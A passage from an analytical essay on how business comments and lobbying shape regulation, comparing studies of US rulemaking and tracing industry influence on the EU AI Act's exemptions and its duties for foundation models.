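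The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee has found more influence than this. Her *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019) reviews a study of 40 rules and almost 1,500 comments in which coders compared each draft rule with the final version. Rules tended to move in the direction commenters wanted, and specific requests from interest groups often appeared in the final text. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

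These findings conflict less than they seem to. Love counted what happened after each citation, while the Yackees measured how rules moved overall. If an agency cites 30 comments and changes the text after ten, Love would count no change for two thirds of them, yet the ten changes could still move the whole rule towards business. Love would also count no change when a company asks an agency to keep a clause and the agency keeps it, even though the company got what it wanted. The studies also cover different periods. Agencies may have become more concerned with protecting themselves in court since the 1990s, or the older and smaller samples may have been unusual.

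Whether an agency makes a change also depends on what the comment asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies agreed more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer language, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. Agencies gave detailed answers to challenges to a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them. A trade body could therefore truthfully report that an agency had accepted many of its requests, even if all the accepted requests concerned wording.

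Comparing a draft with the final text can also miss influence that came before the draft. Yackee (2011) criticised most research for ignoring how agencies decide what to propose. In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues studied 36 transport rules that began with an advance notice. Early commenters appeared to shape the proposals and sometimes to stop ones they opposed. Later work by Yackee suggested that unrecorded conversations with officials had a similar effect. In AI policy, the European Commission cited business opposition when it left a reversed burden of proof out of its 2022 liability proposal, which a comparison starting from that draft would have missed.

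None of these studies measured influence on an AI safety rule. They cover binding US regulations, and the closest AI equivalent, the Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting rule, never became final. Aaronson and Moreno studied Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that policymakers were not responsive to the comments they received on AI. But they looked for public evidence that officials had used the comments. This tests feedback to commenters rather than influence, because a government can adopt a suggestion without saying so, or thank commenters without adopting anything they suggested.

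In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues used interviews to study regulatory capture in AI policy, in which regulated firms shape rules to benefit themselves or preserve their power. Tran and colleagues cite the study for the concern that AI regulators depend on expertise that these firms are often best placed to supply. Interviews can uncover channels of influence that don't appear in public dockets, though interviewees may be wrong about what changed a text.

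### Why a duty becomes weaker

Suppose a draft requires outside testing, trade bodies object, and the final text only encourages it. There are several possible explanations, and each predicts something different. The objection may have worked because of who made it or because it was right. Or the government may have lacked the power to impose the duty, or a new government may have had other priorities.

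| Explanation | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The change follows the objection, copies its substance, and goes further than its merits justify | Strongest where officials cite the opposition itself, as the Commission did on the burden of proof |
| A sound objection | Independent evidence confirms the problem, people with no financial interest raise it too, and the change only fixes that problem | The EU code's exemption for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator |
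| Legal limits | The parent law does not allow the duty, whoever objects | A general duty to report near misses, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by actual harm |
| A change of government | Several duties fall together, including ones that industry had accepted | The US reporting rule, which CCIA had asked only to amend |

Failed requests are as informative as successful ones. The EU's code allows exemptions for practical problems, such as a lack of qualified evaluators, but omits the one Microsoft wanted for companies with enough expertise of their own. This is more consistent with drafters accepting sound objections than with them yielding to influential companies. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found something similar at the US financial markets regulator, which responded more to the quality of comments from members of Congress than to the members' institutional power.

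Interest groups also have less influence when the law is clear. Yackee found that agencies responded less to them when Congress's instructions were clear. The EU's code seems to fit this pattern on incident reporting, which the AI Act already required.

The exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules is harder to judge. In 2022, OpenAI asked for the rules to exclude tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and Uber complained to the Commission that the draft treated all AI used in employment as high-risk. Lawmakers then added an exemption that Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The companies' objection was reasonable, because a tool that drafts a job advertisement for a person to edit is much less dangerous than one that rejects applicants.

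But lawmakers could have dealt with the objection just by listing harmless tasks. They also let providers judge whether a system qualified, although the European Parliament's legal service had warned that a compromise along these lines "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously". The objection was sound, but it does not explain why lawmakers left that judgment to providers. Industry influence is a better explanation, though authorities' limited capacity to review every system may have contributed.

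Other governments and outside events can also explain a change. In October 2022 the US government told EU negotiators that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). OpenAI had made a similar argument a month earlier. By February 2023 the Parliament and the member states had both postponed the question, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* records, and companies appeared to be getting their way.

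ChatGPT's popularity then surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June, despite months of intense lobbying, the Parliament voted for specific duties on foundation models. It did not classify them all as high-risk, so the companies avoided the strictest option but failed to keep their models out of the law.

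It is unclear whether Microsoft's request to remove independent experts influenced the final Act. The Act does not explicitly require outside evaluators for foundation models, which matches what Microsoft wanted. But the US government had also suggested, in August 2023, that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and France and Germany had AI companies of their own to protect. To separate these causes, researchers would need the successive drafts from the closed negotiations and a record of who proposed each deletion.
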